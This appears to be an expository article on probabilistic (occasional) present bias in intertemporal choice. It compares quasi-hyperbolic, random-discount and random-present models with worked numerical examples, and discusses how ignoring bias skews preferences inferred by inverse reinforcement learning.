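# Probabilistic hyperbolic discounting: modelling present bias that comes and goes, and inferring preferences from biased choices

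## What it means for present bias to come and go

Probabilistic hyperbolic discounting models choices between a smaller reward now and a larger reward later. It applies to people who plan to wait for the larger reward and often do, but sometimes take the smaller one when the moment comes. In the model, these lapses come from present bias, which is extra weight on immediate outcomes beyond the ordinary discounting of later ones. At each decision, the person is present-biased with probability p and otherwise discounts the future at a steady rate, whereas the usual economic models treat present bias as a constant trait.

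Suppose a person can have 6 units of enjoyment today or 10 tomorrow. Ordinary discounting multiplies value by δ = 0.95 for each day of delay. Present bias is active on 30% of days (p = 0.3), and on those days it also halves the value of any delayed reward (β = 0.5). On an unbiased day, 10 units tomorrow are worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which beats 6, so the person waits. On a biased day they are worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 = 4.75, so the person takes the 6. Over many such days, the person takes the smaller reward about 30% of the time.

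If both rewards come one day later, the person makes a binding choice today between 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after. Neither reward is immediate, so the bias, when active, halves both. The 10 is still worth more, so the person always chooses to wait for it.

| Value today of | 6 today | 10 tomorrow | 6 tomorrow | 10 the day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased day (70%) | 6 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 9.03 |
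| Biased day (30%) | 6 | 4.75 | 2.85 | 4.51 |

The units are enjoyment rather than dollars because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress in *Present Bias*, discounting applies to the timing of utility (how good or bad an experience is for the person), not the timing of payments. Someone with savings can accept a cheque dated tomorrow and still buy lunch today, so their choice between dated sums of money need not reflect any impatience about lunch. They cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared money with unpleasant work and found present bias only for the work.

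### Three ways to discount

A discount function D(d) gives the weight a person puts on an outcome d days away. Under exponential discounting,

D(d) = δ^d.

*Temptation* (2024) traces this form to Samuelson in 1937. Each day of delay multiplies value by the same δ, whether the day is tomorrow or a year off. Delaying two rewards by the same amount therefore shrinks their values in the same proportion and never changes which one the person prefers.

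Psychologists who studied how animals respond to delay proposed hyperbolic discounting instead:

D(d) = 1/(1 + kd),

where k sets the steepness. With k = 1, the first day of delay removes half of a reward's value, the second removes a third of what remains, and the thirty-first removes about 3%. This is enough to produce a reversal. Ten units tomorrow are worth 5, less than the 6 available now, but with both rewards a day later the comparison is 3.33 against 3 and the larger reward wins.

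Quasi-hyperbolic discounting puts the whole of the extra steepness at the border between now and later:

D(0) = 1, and D(d) = βδ^d for d ≥ 1.

The formula gives exponential discounting when β = 1 and present bias when β is below 1. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, restate it as two discount rates, 1 − βδ over the first period and 1 − δ over every later one. In the 6-or-10 example, a biased person discounts by 52.5% over the first day and by 5% over each later day.

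O'Donoghue and Rabin use a simple calculation to show why one constant discount rate cannot describe both short-term and long-term choices. Suppose someone cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If they discount exponentially, a year's delay leaves a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, but nobody cares forty times more about now than about next year. By that test, the example's δ of 0.95 is far too low and suits only choices a few days apart. The example doesn't depend on this value, because the person makes all the same choices with δ = 1.

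Probabilistic hyperbolic discounting, as defined here, takes the quasi-hyperbolic formula and lets β change from one decision to the next. It equals 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, afresh each time. (So the "hyperbolic" in the name is loose.)

### Broken plans, and whether people see them coming

Time inconsistency means reversing an earlier plan without learning anything new. A runner who skips training because she twisted her ankle is not inconsistent if she would have agreed in advance to skip it in that event. Ericson and Laibson therefore compare what a person wants in advance for a later date, in given circumstances, with what that person wants in the same circumstances once the date arrives.

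Their example is a choice between exercise and a nap. Exercise has an immediate cost c and a later health benefit b, and with δ = 1 a present-biased person naps today but plans to exercise tomorrow whenever b > c > βb. With c = 6, b = 10 and β = 0.5, exercising today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the person naps. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2, so they plan to do it. A person who is always biased makes this plan every day and never carries it out, whereas someone whose bias is absent on 70% of days exercises on those days.

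Farmers in Western Kenya show something like this pattern with fertiliser. *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) reports that 97.7% of the farmers in a demonstration programme planned to use it the following season, and that 36.4% of those farmers did. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and on its own it cannot establish a bias that comes and goes. Some farmers may have met an unexpected expense, which would count as news. The figure would also be the same if about a third of the farmers always followed through and the rest never did. The paper's fuller model allows for such a mixture, and in its calibration 14% of farmers are always patient, 17% are always impatient, and 69% have patience that varies from period to period.

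p can also describe changes in a person's circumstances rather than random changes in their mind. Duflo and colleagues offer a reading of their model in which a tempting occasion, such as a party, turns up in some periods and the farmer does not value it in the others. p is then the frequency of parties. This reading affects what an observer may conclude from the farmer's choices, because the smaller reward may be worth more on the day of a party. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that much apparent variation in present bias across contexts is really variation in tastes and constraints.

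People also differ in how well they foresee their own later bias. Sophisticated people foresee it, naive people don't, and partially naive people fall in between. In the constant-bias model, partial naivety means expecting a β closer to 1 than the true one. When the bias comes and goes, a person can also be wrong about how often it will occur. In Duflo and colleagues' model, a farmer who is patient now overestimates the chance of being patient next time.

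Such beliefs don't affect a single choice between 6 now and 10 tomorrow, but they matter when today's decision depends on a forecast of tomorrow's. Suppose it is Monday, an unbiased day, and Tuesday will bring a choice between 6 immediately and 10 on Wednesday. A sophisticated person expects to wait with probability 0.7, so they value the prospect at 0.7 × 9.03 + 0.3 × 5.7, or about 8.03. Without the option of taking the 6, the prospect would be worth 9.03, so they would give up as much as one unit of enjoyment on Monday to have that option removed. A fully naive person would give up nothing. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) notes, however, that even a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter can give in to a smaller, sooner reward.

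Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" because they think "bias" implies a mistake. They describe models of temptation in which people choose impatiently for today and patiently for tomorrow although their underlying preferences never conflict. In probabilistic hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, the person's long-run preferences, given by the ranking at β = 1, are the standard, and a biased choice is a departure from them. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the same standard but grant that economists have not agreed on one.

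### Why an average bias gives the wrong answer

Replacing the fluctuating bias with its mean gives wrong predictions in the example. The mean β is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A person with that β values 10 units tomorrow at 0.85 × 9.5, or about 8.1. That is more than 6, so they wait every day, whereas the person whose bias fluctuates takes the 6 on 30% of days.

The person takes the 6 whenever β × 9.5 is below 6, that is, whenever β is below about 0.63. How often they take it depends on how often β falls below that cut-off, and the mean of β is not enough to determine this. No fixed β can reproduce their behaviour, because it would always lie on the same side of the cut-off and give the same choice every day.

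*Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) starts from this all-or-nothing quality of constant bias. Its example is a student whose homework takes twice as much effort with each day of delay. The bias is a factor b that multiplies the perceived effort of working today, so the student puts the work off whenever b exceeds 2. In the paper's illustration, b is 1 (no bias) with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3. If the deadline is far enough off, the student finishes on the third day on average. The mean of b is 7/3, a little above 2, so a student with that constant bias would wait until the last possible day. Here averaging makes the person look more biased than they are, but in the 6-or-10 case it made them look unbiased, so there is no general correction for it.

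Someone might defend the constant by adding random error. The standard way to do so is softmax choice, a rule by which better options are chosen more often but not always. The probability of taking the smaller reward is

P(take) = exp(αV_take) / [exp(αV_take) + exp(αV_wait)],

where the V's are the discounted values and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they nearly always choose the better one. With a suitable α, a person with a constant β of 0.85, or with no bias at all, will take the 6 on 30% of days. The difference appears in other choices.

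| Share of choices for the smaller reward | 6 now or 10 tomorrow | 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after | 7 now or 10 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleeting bias, no random error | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Fleeting bias, α = 1 | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Constant β = 0.85, no random error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant β = 0.85, α = 0.41 | 30% | 24% | 39% |
| Constant β = 0.7, α = 1.3 | 30% | 5% | 61% |
| No bias, α = 0.24 | 30% | 31% | 35% |

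An unbiased person who makes random errors gets postponed choices wrong about as often as immediate ones, so the middle column distinguishes random error from fleeting bias. A constant β of 0.7 is harder to distinguish, because it gives results close to those of fleeting bias on the first two choices and differs clearly only on the third. Raising the immediate reward from 6 to 7 hardly affects a person with fleeting bias, who would already take 6 on biased days and still prefers to wait on other days. A person with the constant bias is nearly indifferent at 6, so the extra unit doubles how often they take the immediate reward.

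### Reading preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from their actions, given a model of how they choose. The observer looks for the values that would make the person's choices likely under that model. If the observer correctly assumes that the person is unbiased and makes random errors, those errors matter little, because the person still picks the better option more often, and with enough choices the observer can work out by how much they prefer it. Present bias always favours the immediate reward, so ignoring it skews the estimate. Suppose the observer knows the immediate reward is worth 6, assumes δ = 0.95, α = 1 and no bias, and sees the person wait for a larger reward on 70% of days. The best-fitting value for the larger reward is about 7.2, although its true value is 10. A thousand more days of choices would tighten the estimate around 7.2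 without moving it towards 10. If the person were biased on 70% of days, the estimate would fall to about 5.4, and the observer would conclude that the person likes the larger reward less than the smaller one. To recover the true values, the observer needs a model that includes the bias.

### Other meanings of "probabilistic"

Probability discounting is a different idea with a confusingly similar name. It is the devaluing of uncertain rewards: as *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* defines it, people give a reward less value as the chance of receiving it falls. Write q for that chance and O = (1 − q)/q for the odds against. The simple hyperbolic version, as *Comparison of probabilistic choice models in humans* sets it out, is then

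V = A/(1 + kO),

where A is the value of the reward when it is certain. For 10 units with a 70% chance of arriving, k = 1 gives a value of 7, exactly the expected amount, and k = 2 gives about 5.4, which reflects an aversion to uncertainty. The two literatures share a curve because the psychologist Howard Rachlin and his colleagues hypothesised that odds against a reward play the same role as delay (someone who repeats a long-odds gamble waits a long time, on average, for a win). Later studies have cast doubt on the equivalence. In the 6-or-10 example both rewards are certain to arrive. The probability p belongs to the state of the person choosing.

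Uncertainty can also produce a hyperbolic discount curve in people who have no present bias. Ericson and Laibson describe people who think that a promised reward may fall through at some constant but unknown rate. The longer the reward remains available, the more likely it is that the rate is low, so these people discount distant delays less steeply than near ones. Their preferences are consistent over time, so they have no reason to restrict their future choices.

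"Probabilistic hyperbolic discounting" is a working label, not an established term, but economists have published similar models under other names. The closest is by Duflo and colleagues, whose farmers are "stochastically present biased", but their p is the probability of being patient, and β is below 1 even in the patient state. Gravin and colleagues use the term variable present bias and allow the bias to follow any distribution. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), people receive a new discount factor each period but have time-consistent preferences. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) has the most similar title, but in its model, the present ends and the future begins at a random time.

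## Choosing a formula for a bias that comes and goes

Two papers describe something close to "probabilistic hyperbolic discounting", although neither gives its model that name. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) assigns a probability to each of several possible values of k, the steepness of the hyperbola. If 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 are equally likely, the average of the three discount curves behaves like a hyperbola whose k starts at 0.02 and falls towards about 0.016 as the delay grows. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) identifies this limit as the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the possible values. Both papers average the curves before anyone chooses, so a person who follows the average makes the same choice every time. To let someone wait on Monday and give in on Tuesday, a model has to draw a new random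 value at each choice.

### The constant bias that came first

In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz gave the first formal account of people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant one. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that he also showed that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind when the weight on an outcome depends solely on its delay. Time consistency requires that a person's relative weight on two dates s days apart stay the same as the dates draw nearer, so D(t + s)/D(t) must equal D(s)/D(0), where D(t) is the weight on an outcome t days away. Since D(0) = 1, it follows that D(t + s) = D(t)D(s), and only exponential curves have this property. With any other curve, people's plans can conflict with their later choices. Laibson (1997) recalls Strotz's observation that people will pay to restrict what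 they can do later.

Psychologists supplied the evidence of reversals. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* quotes George Ainslie and a co-author, who described how animals and people come to prefer "poorer, earlier alternatives" once these are close at hand. The formula with β and δ has a separate origin in 1968, when Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote it down to model generations that save for their descendants. According to Montiel Olea and Strzalecki, Laibson was the first to apply it to one person's choices. He kept β constant, so present bias in his model does not vary from day to day.

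### Why authors added chance

The papers that make some part of this formula random address different problems. Gravin and colleagues objected to the prediction that a student either starts at once or delays until the deadline. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) points to a similar jump in the value people put on their future options. Suppose that β is always 0.5 and δ is 0.95, and that on Monday a person who foresees the bias considers a choice they will face on Tuesday, between an immediate reward and 10 units on Wednesday. If the immediate reward is 4.7, they expect to wait, and by their long-run preferences the choice is worth 9.03 on Monday. Raising the immediate reward to 4.8 makes them expect to give in, which cuts that value by about half, to 4.56.

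If β varies smoothly from one occasion to the next, the chance of giving in rises gradually with the immediate reward and the jump disappears. If β has only two possible values, the jump shrinks but remains. For example, when β is 0.5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 1, the value falls from 9.03 to 7.69 at the jump.

Other authors started by observing that people often choose differently when they face the same pair of options again. Lu and Saito (2018), in *Random Intertemporal Choice*, give two explanations. A person's patience may shift with bodily and emotional states that they cannot predict, or the choices may come from many people who differ in ways the analyst cannot see.

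Harris and Laibson (2013), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, chose their formula because they wanted a model with a single solution. When people foresee their own bias, each day's choice depends on what they expect to do on later days, and the standard model often allows several self-fulfilling sets of expectations.

### Occasional bias

Let u_t be the enjoyment a person has on day t. With occasional bias, the person ranks the options at each decision by

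U_t = u_t + β_t(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + …),

where β_t equals β with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, independently of every other decision. Chance affects only the weight of the future as a whole against the present, so future outcomes keep their exponential proportions to one another on every kind of day.

More generally, β_t can follow any distribution. A person then takes x now over y tomorrow with probability

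P(take x) = P(β_t < x/(δy)).

If β_t can only be 0.5 or 1, this probability rises in steps as the immediate reward grows. When the alternative is 10 units tomorrow, the person never takes an immediate reward below 4.75, takes one between 4.75 and 9.5 on 30% of days, and always takes one above 9.5. If β_t is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, they take 6 units on 26% of days, 7 on 47% and 8 on 68%. Few people are likely to react in sharp steps, so the two-valued version is best seen as a simplification.

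Gravin and colleagues use the general version in a different notation. Multiplying today's effort by their factor b produces the same ranking as dividing all later effort by b, so β = 1/b. Their homework example is occasional bias with β = 1/3, p = 2/3 and δ = 1. In their model, a person plans each day as though they would follow the route that takes the least effort from tomorrow onwards, which makes them naive. The formula for U_t only determines how a person ranks outcomes today, so naivety is a separate assumption, and a modeller could make a different one about how the person expects to behave tomorrow.

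### Temptation and hot states

Dekel and Lipman's random Strotz model covers more than changes in β. It describes a person who chooses in advance which options will be open to them later. They judge the options by a stable ranking u, but their later choice will follow a ranking w that they don't know in advance. The value of a set of options is the average, over the possible w, of the u-value of the option that w ranks highest. In occasional bias, w is the ranking with β = 0.5 on 30% of occasions and agrees with u on the rest.

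An even more similar model appears in *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009), where a tempted self makes the choice with a constant probability and an untempted self makes it otherwise. Dekel and Lipman classify this model as a special case of their own model.

They also found that random lapses can look like successful self-control to anyone who observes only advance choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had proposed a model in which people resist temptation through effort. Suppose that by a person's stable ranking waiting is worth 9.5 and taking the immediate reward is worth 6, and that the effort of resisting subtracts 3. Waiting is worth 3.5 more than the immediate reward, which outweighs the effort, so the person always resists, and the occasion is worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 to them.

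Dekel and Lipman's construction produces a second person, who never spends effort on resistance. This person gives the stable ranking a random weight A, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and waits only if 3.5A exceeds 3. That happens with probability 1/7, so the occasion is worth 1/7 × 9.5 + 6/7 × 6, which is again 6.5. Avoiding the temptation is worth exactly the same to both people, although the first always waits and the second usually gives in. An observer therefore has to see their later choices as well to tell them apart.

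Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, let the probability of a lapse depend on the person's history and surroundings. In their model, an environmental cue can push an addicted person into a "hot" mode, in which they take the substance regardless of their preferences. In the "cold" mode, they consider all the consequences, including how using today affects the chance of entering the hot mode later.

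When the choice is between a tempting reward now and another reward later, the hot mode acts like β_t = 0. A person in this mode would take a single unit now over 10 tomorrow, whereas someone with β = 0.5 would wait for the 10 unless offered at least 4.75 now. Bernheim and Rangel regard much drug use by addicts as a mistake, and they assume that addicts understand their susceptibility and manage it. The person therefore partly controls the equivalent of p, because avoiding a cue lowers it and past use raises it.

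### A present that ends at a random moment

Harris and Laibson keep β constant and make the length of the present random. They treat a person as a series of selves, each of whom controls decisions for a while before the next takes over. A self's present is the period when it is in control, and its future is everything after that. The present ends with a constant hazard λ, so while it lasts, the chance of its ending in any brief interval dt is λdt. Its average length is 1/λ, and the probability that it lasts longer than t is e^(−λt).

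Throughout, the self discounts at the long-run rate γ = −ln δ, and once the present has ended it also applies the factor β. The expected weight on an outcome at delay t is therefore

D(t) = e^(−γt)[e^(−λt) + β(1 − e^(−λt))].

With δ = 0.95 per day, γ is about 0.051 per day. The weights below use β = 0.5 and a present that lasts, on average, either an hour (λ = 24 per day) or ten days (λ = 0.1 per day).

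| Average length of the present | Weight after 1 hour | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.682 | 0.475 | 0.451 | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| Ten days | 0.996 | 0.905 | 0.821 | 0.409 | 0.113 |

Almost the whole effect of β arrives within a few hours when the present is short, but it builds up over weeks when the present is long. By the thirtieth day the two weights are nearly equal, because the present has probably ended in both cases. The discount rate starts at γ + λ(1 − β), which is about 12 per day for the short present and 0.10 per day for the long one, and declines towards γ. If λ = 0, the present never ends and the formula is exponential.

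In the 6-or-10 example, 10 units tomorrow are worth 4.75 with the short present and 9.05 with the long one, so the person takes the 6 in the first case and waits in the second. The choice switches when the average present is about 18 hours long. The person doesn't know when the present will end, so they choose by the expected weight. That weight is the same on Monday and Tuesday, so the formula doesn't produce random lapses, even though the present ends at random.

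Harris and Laibson also offer a second reading with no randomness, in which a new self appears at every instant and discounts by D(t) with certainty. Both readings lead to the same behaviour, but they prefer the random one because it needs only standard mathematics. They focus mainly on the case where λ grows without limit and the present shrinks to an instant. The discount curve then drops immediately from 1 to β and declines exponentially from there, and a single differential equation describes a person's saving.

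This equation has only one solution when investment returns are uncertain. It also predicts that if returns are low enough, people's spending falls abruptly when their savings run out. Time-consistent models of saving cannot produce this drop. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* applies the same formula to a company and finds that present-biased managers start paying dividends sooner, which lowers the company's value.

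### One random discount factor for every delay

In Lu and Saito's model a person draws a whole discount curve at the moment of decision and uses it to compare all the options. If μ is the probability distribution over possible curves D, and f_t and g_t are what the options f and g deliver at time t, the probability of choosing f is

P(f) = μ{D : Σ D(t)u(f_t) ≥ Σ D(t)u(g_t) for every other option g}.

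This is the share of discount curves under which f is best. The enjoyment function u is fixed, so only the discounting is random.

If every curve in the distribution is exponential, the person in effect draws one δ and applies it to every delay. Lu and Saito also consider the case where every curve is quasi-hyperbolic and both β and δ can vary. For a single decision, occasional bias is an example of this second case, with δ fixed at 0.95 and β either 0.5 or 1.

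The purely exponential version behaves differently when both rewards are in the future. Let δ be 0.95 with probability 0.7 and 0.475 with probability 0.3. With the low value, 10 units tomorrow are worth 4.75 today, as on a biased day, so the person takes 6 now 30% of the time. When they choose between 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after, they compare 6δ with 10δ². Dividing both by δ gives the original comparison of 6 with 10δ, so they again choose the smaller reward 30% of the time.

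Lu and Saito call this property Stochastic Stationarity, which means that postponing all the options equally leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The corresponding property for deterministic choices is enough to establish exponential discounting, but for random choices Lu and Saito need a further condition, which amounts to requiring that no curve becomes steeper with delay. Their quasi-hyperbolic version keeps Stochastic Stationarity only when all the options are at least one period away.

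Lu and Saito prove that the choice probabilities for pairs of options determine the distribution μ uniquely. The proof assumes that an observer knows those probabilities for every pair, which they admit would be difficult to arrange. In their basic model, the person makes all the choices within a short interval, before receiving anything, so the model does not cover broken plans. To cover those, they extend the model to choices that the same person makes at several dates.

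*Variable time preference* (He, Golman and Bhatia, 2019) combines a random δ with softmax error. It considers a choice between $5 now and $10 in a month, followed by the same choice with a month added to both dates. When the average monthly δ is between about 0.46 and 0.50, the most common choice is the $5 in the near pair and the $10 in the distant pair. This looks like present bias even though every draw of δ gives exponential discounting.

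The effect arises because softmax errors are more frequent when the options are close in value. In an example with α = 1 and an average δ of 0.48, the draws range from 0.23 to 0.73. On the least patient draw, the person picks the $5 with probability 94% in the near pair but only 65% in the distant one, because heavy discounting shrinks both distant values and the difference between them. On the most patient draw, the probability of picking the $5 rises only from 9% to 16%. Postponing both options therefore reduces impatient choices on some draws more than it increases them on others, so the person becomes more likely to wait overall. He and colleagues show that this shift requires both sources of randomness. In a computer search over many choices and parameter values, they found such reversals in 0.73% of cases and never found the opposite pattern.

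They then fitted the model to the choices of 81 students, who had each answered 60 questions four times. It accounted for individual choice probabilities better than hyperbolic discounting did. Because the students were choosing between hypothetical sums of money, the result supports fluctuating patience more strongly than it counts against a bias towards immediate enjoyment.

Random bias, like a random δ, lets a model explain frequent changes of mind about waiting without also predicting frequent obvious mistakes. A person with a δ of 0.5, for example, values $15 in a month at $7.50. If softmax error were the only source of randomness, they would reject $10 now for $7.50 now as often as for $15 in a month, which is implausible. He and colleagues calculate that if δ also fluctuates, the person picks $10 now over $7.50 now in 92.4% of cases and over $15 in a month in 80.0%. No change in δ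 or β can make $7.50 now better than $10 now.

### A new discount factor each period

*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* also draws a discount factor at random, but each draw covers only the step from one period to the next. If c_t is consumption in period t, the person's utility is

u(c₁) + δ₁u(c₂) + δ₁δ₂u(c₃) + …,

and they learn each δ_t only when period t arrives. A low factor on Monday therefore reduces the value of Tuesday and Wednesday alike, without affecting the comparison between the two. Tuesday's own factor will govern that comparison.

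Suppose again that each factor is 0.95 with probability 0.7 and 0.475 with probability 0.3. Offered 6 now or 10 tomorrow, the person takes the 6 on 30% of days. If they must decide today between 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after, they use the average factor, about 0.81, for the second step and always choose the 10. Occasional bias gives the same results.

| Share of choices for the smaller reward, without softmax error | What is random | 6 now or 10 tomorrow | 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after |
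|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional bias (β = 0.5, p = 0.3) | Weight of the whole future at this decision | 30% | 0% |
| Random end of the present, one hour on average | When the future begins | 100% | 0% |
| Random end of the present, ten days on average | When the future begins | 0% | 0% |
| One δ for every delay | Discounting over all delays at this decision | 30% | 30% |
| New δ each period | Discounting from this period to the next | 30% | 0% |

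But the person with a new factor each period isn't time-inconsistent. On Monday they already agree that taking the 6 on Tuesday will be right if Tuesday's factor turns out to be low. The low factor counts as new information, like the runner's twisted ankle.

On a patient Monday, a person with a new factor each period values Tuesday's choice at 8.03, as does a sophisticated person with occasional bias. Removing the 6 would raise that value to 9.03 for the person with occasional bias but lower it to 7.67 for the person with a new factor each period, because on an impatient Tuesday they would have to take a reward that they had good reason not to want.

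Mistaken beliefs can make the two accounts describe the same behaviour again. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* considers a borrower who thinks that each new factor may be high, although it is always low. As the borrower's confidence in a high factor approaches certainty, their preferences and beliefs become those of a fully naive person with a constant present bias. The two accounts then differ only in the standard for judging the borrower's choices.

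### How long an episode lasts

An independent draw every day makes long runs of bias rare. With p = 0.3, the probability that five consecutive days are all biased is about 0.2%. If the cause is stress, an illness or a craving, the bias may well persist from one day to the next. The model can allow for this simply by making today's state depend on yesterday's. For example, a biased day could follow a biased day with probability 0.8 and an unbiased day with probability 0.086. The bias is still active on 30% of days, but an episode now lasts five days on average rather than 1.4, and the probability of five consecutive biased days rises to about 12%.

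When bias persists from one day to the next, a sophisticated person who is unbiased today also has less reason to guard against tomorrow's temptation. If bias is drawn independently each day, they would give up one unit of enjoyment on an unbiased Monday to have Tuesday's temptation removed. With persistent episodes, they would give up only 0.28 units, because Tuesday will probably be unbiased too. They might therefore take few precautions while unbiased and need them badly once an episode has begun.

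If episodes last for days, each participant in a one-hour experiment stays in a single state, so answers vary between people rather than within one person's answers. At the extreme, episodes never end and 30% of people are always biased. Lu and Saito's model fits all of these cases equally well when the data are the shares of a group making each choice, because it doesn't require each member to keep the same discount curve.

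Most of these authors assume independent draws, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Bernheim and Rangel are the exception, because in their model using a drug today raises the chance of a hot state later. Lapses therefore cluster even if cues turn up independently.

### How long "now" lasts

The β–δ formula gives extra weight to the current period without fixing how long that period is. Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, tested how much the length matters in a model of saving with a constant β of 0.5. They solved the model in continuous time and with periods of a year, half a year and about two weeks, adjusting interest rates and other quantities to match.

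The annual version gave absurd results. At some levels of wealth, an extra penny would make a person cut their spending for the year by about 40%. This happens because sophisticated people try to influence their later selves. If a little more wealth next year would lead their next year's self to spend less, they have a reason to save more now, and this effect grows as you work backwards through many years.

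With periods of two weeks or less, the oddities disappeared and period length hardly affected the results. Unpredictable gains and losses make it hard for a person to control what their later selves do, and a long period averages these shocks out. Laibson and Maxted also cite experiments in which present bias operates over minutes to days, well inside the range that gives stable results. The one-day period in the 6-or-10 example is therefore reasonable, but an annual model with β = 0.5 would treat the whole coming year as "now".

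When β changes at random, a case Laibson and Maxted didn't study, the length of the period also sets how often the person draws a new state. Suppose a tempting reward is available for all 16 waking hours of a day and one biased hour is enough for the person to take it. If a modeller switches from days to hours but leaves p at 0.3, the chance of a lapse during the day rises from 30% to 99.7%. To keep it at 30%, the modeller has to lower p to 2.2% per hour. The discount factor also needs converting, from 0.95 per day to 0.998 per hour, but β stays at 0.5 because it measures the gap between now and later, not a rate per unit of time.

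Specifying how often episodes begin and end is safer. If they begin at a rate of 0.086 per unbiased day and end at a rate of 0.2 per biased day, the bias is active 0.086/(0.086 + 0.2), or 30%, of the time. The modeller can then shorten the model's time period without changing how often the modelled person's episodes occur or how long they last.

### What speaks for each formula

Occasional bias is the most natural choice for modelling people who plan to wait, usually do so, and regard their lapses as mistakes. It adds only p to the β–δ formula and keeps long-run preferences as a clear standard. A continuous distribution for β_t is more realistic where people respond gradually to the size of the immediate reward, but an observer needs to see more choices to learn its shape.

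Harris and Laibson's formula is useful for modelling lifetime saving because it can be solved in settings where the ordinary version gives several answers, or none that make sense. But it is a poor model of a bias that comes and goes, because its bias is always present.

Using a single random δ for every delay removes the need for a separate bias, and He and colleagues' results show that this model is worth considering whenever the data are repeated choices between sums of money paid on different dates. Its weakness is that an impatient draw makes distant rewards almost worthless. On a draw of 0.475, a reward ten days away keeps less than a thousandth of its value, whereas on a biased day with β = 0.5 it keeps about 30%. The model with a separate bias is therefore a much better fit for someone who can't resist dessert tonight but still cares about next week's holiday.

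A model with a new factor each period is better when people stand by their impatient choices, as the Kenyan farmer who spends fertiliser money on a party may do. But if a farmer asks in advance for the money to be locked away, that is a reason to think the spending was a lapse.

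## Predicting behaviour over several decisions

A farmer who asks in advance for the fertiliser money to be locked away is acting on a forecast of their own behaviour. A model of what someone does over several days has to include such a forecast, because putting off a task until tomorrow is attractive only to someone who has some idea of what they will do tomorrow.

Let s be the person's situation (for example, "task not yet done"), a an action, u(s, a) its immediate enjoyment or cost, and s′ the situation it leads to. A naive person plans as if they will never be biased again. The modeller therefore finds the value of the best possible plan,

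V(s) = max over a of [u(s, a) + δV(s′)],

and then assumes that on each day the person picks the action with the highest u(s, a) + β_tδV(s′). V is the value of a plan that the person may not carry out. To find out what really happens, the modeller draws a β_t for each day and follows the person forward.

A sophisticated person values tomorrow by what they will really do. If a* is the action that maximises u(s, a) + β_tδW(s′), then

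W(s) = average over β_t of [u(s, a*) + δW(s′)].

Here β_t affects which action the person takes but not how they value it in advance, because that value comes from their long-run preferences. If there is a deadline, the modeller works backwards from the last day, when no later choices remain. If the person misjudges how often they are biased, the modeller computes W using the person's believed frequency, then simulates the actual days using the true p.

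### A task that can wait

Suppose a task always takes 6 units of effort, and each day of delay requires 1 extra unit the next day. There is no deadline, and δ = 1. On a biased day with β = 0.5, a naive person compares 6 now with 0.5 × (6 + 1) = 3.5 and postpones the task, expecting to do it tomorrow. On an unbiased day, they compare 6 with 7 and do it.

If the bias is constant, they make the same comparison every day and never do the task. If it is active with probability p each day, they do the task on the first unbiased day, after an expected delay of p/(1 − p) days, which is 0.43 days at p = 0.3 and 9 days at p = 0.9. An unbiased person with a free afternoon on only one day in ten would have the same pattern of delays as someone with p = 0.9, so completion dates alone are weak evidence of bias.

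The average bias is misleading here too. At p = 0.3 the mean β is 0.85. A naive person with a constant β of 0.85 would never do the task, because they postpone whenever β is below 6/7 (about 0.857).

The expected delay of 0.43 days also depends on the bias being independent from day to day. With the persistent episodes described earlier, the bias is still active on 30% of days but lasts five days at a time. A person who starts on a biased day then waits five days on average, which raises the expected delay to 1.5 days.

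### When self-knowledge helps

At p = 0.3, a sophisticated person postpones as often as a naive one. On a biased day, they know that they may postpone again tomorrow, so they expect a total cost of 7.43 if they leave the task. But the bias halves this to about 3.7, well below the cost of 6 for doing the task today. Foreseeing the bias makes no difference until p reaches 5/6, when the expected wait is long enough to deter even a biased person from postponing.

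At p = 0.9, a sophisticated person who expected to postpone on every biased day would face a cost of 16 from waiting. Bias halves this to 8, which is still more than the 6 for doing the task now, so they would do it now. But if they were sure they would do it tomorrow, they would postpone it today. A consistent forecast lies between these two. For example, they may do the task on every ninth day, biased or not, and on any unbiased day before that. If they are biased on the eighth day, they prefer to wait for the ninth. If they are biased on the ninth, waiting again under the same plan would cost 0.5 × (6 + 6.13) = 6.06, just over 6, so they act. Any of the next nine days could be the first in this cycle, so there are multiple self-fulfilling expectations, which Harris and Laibson wanted to avoid.

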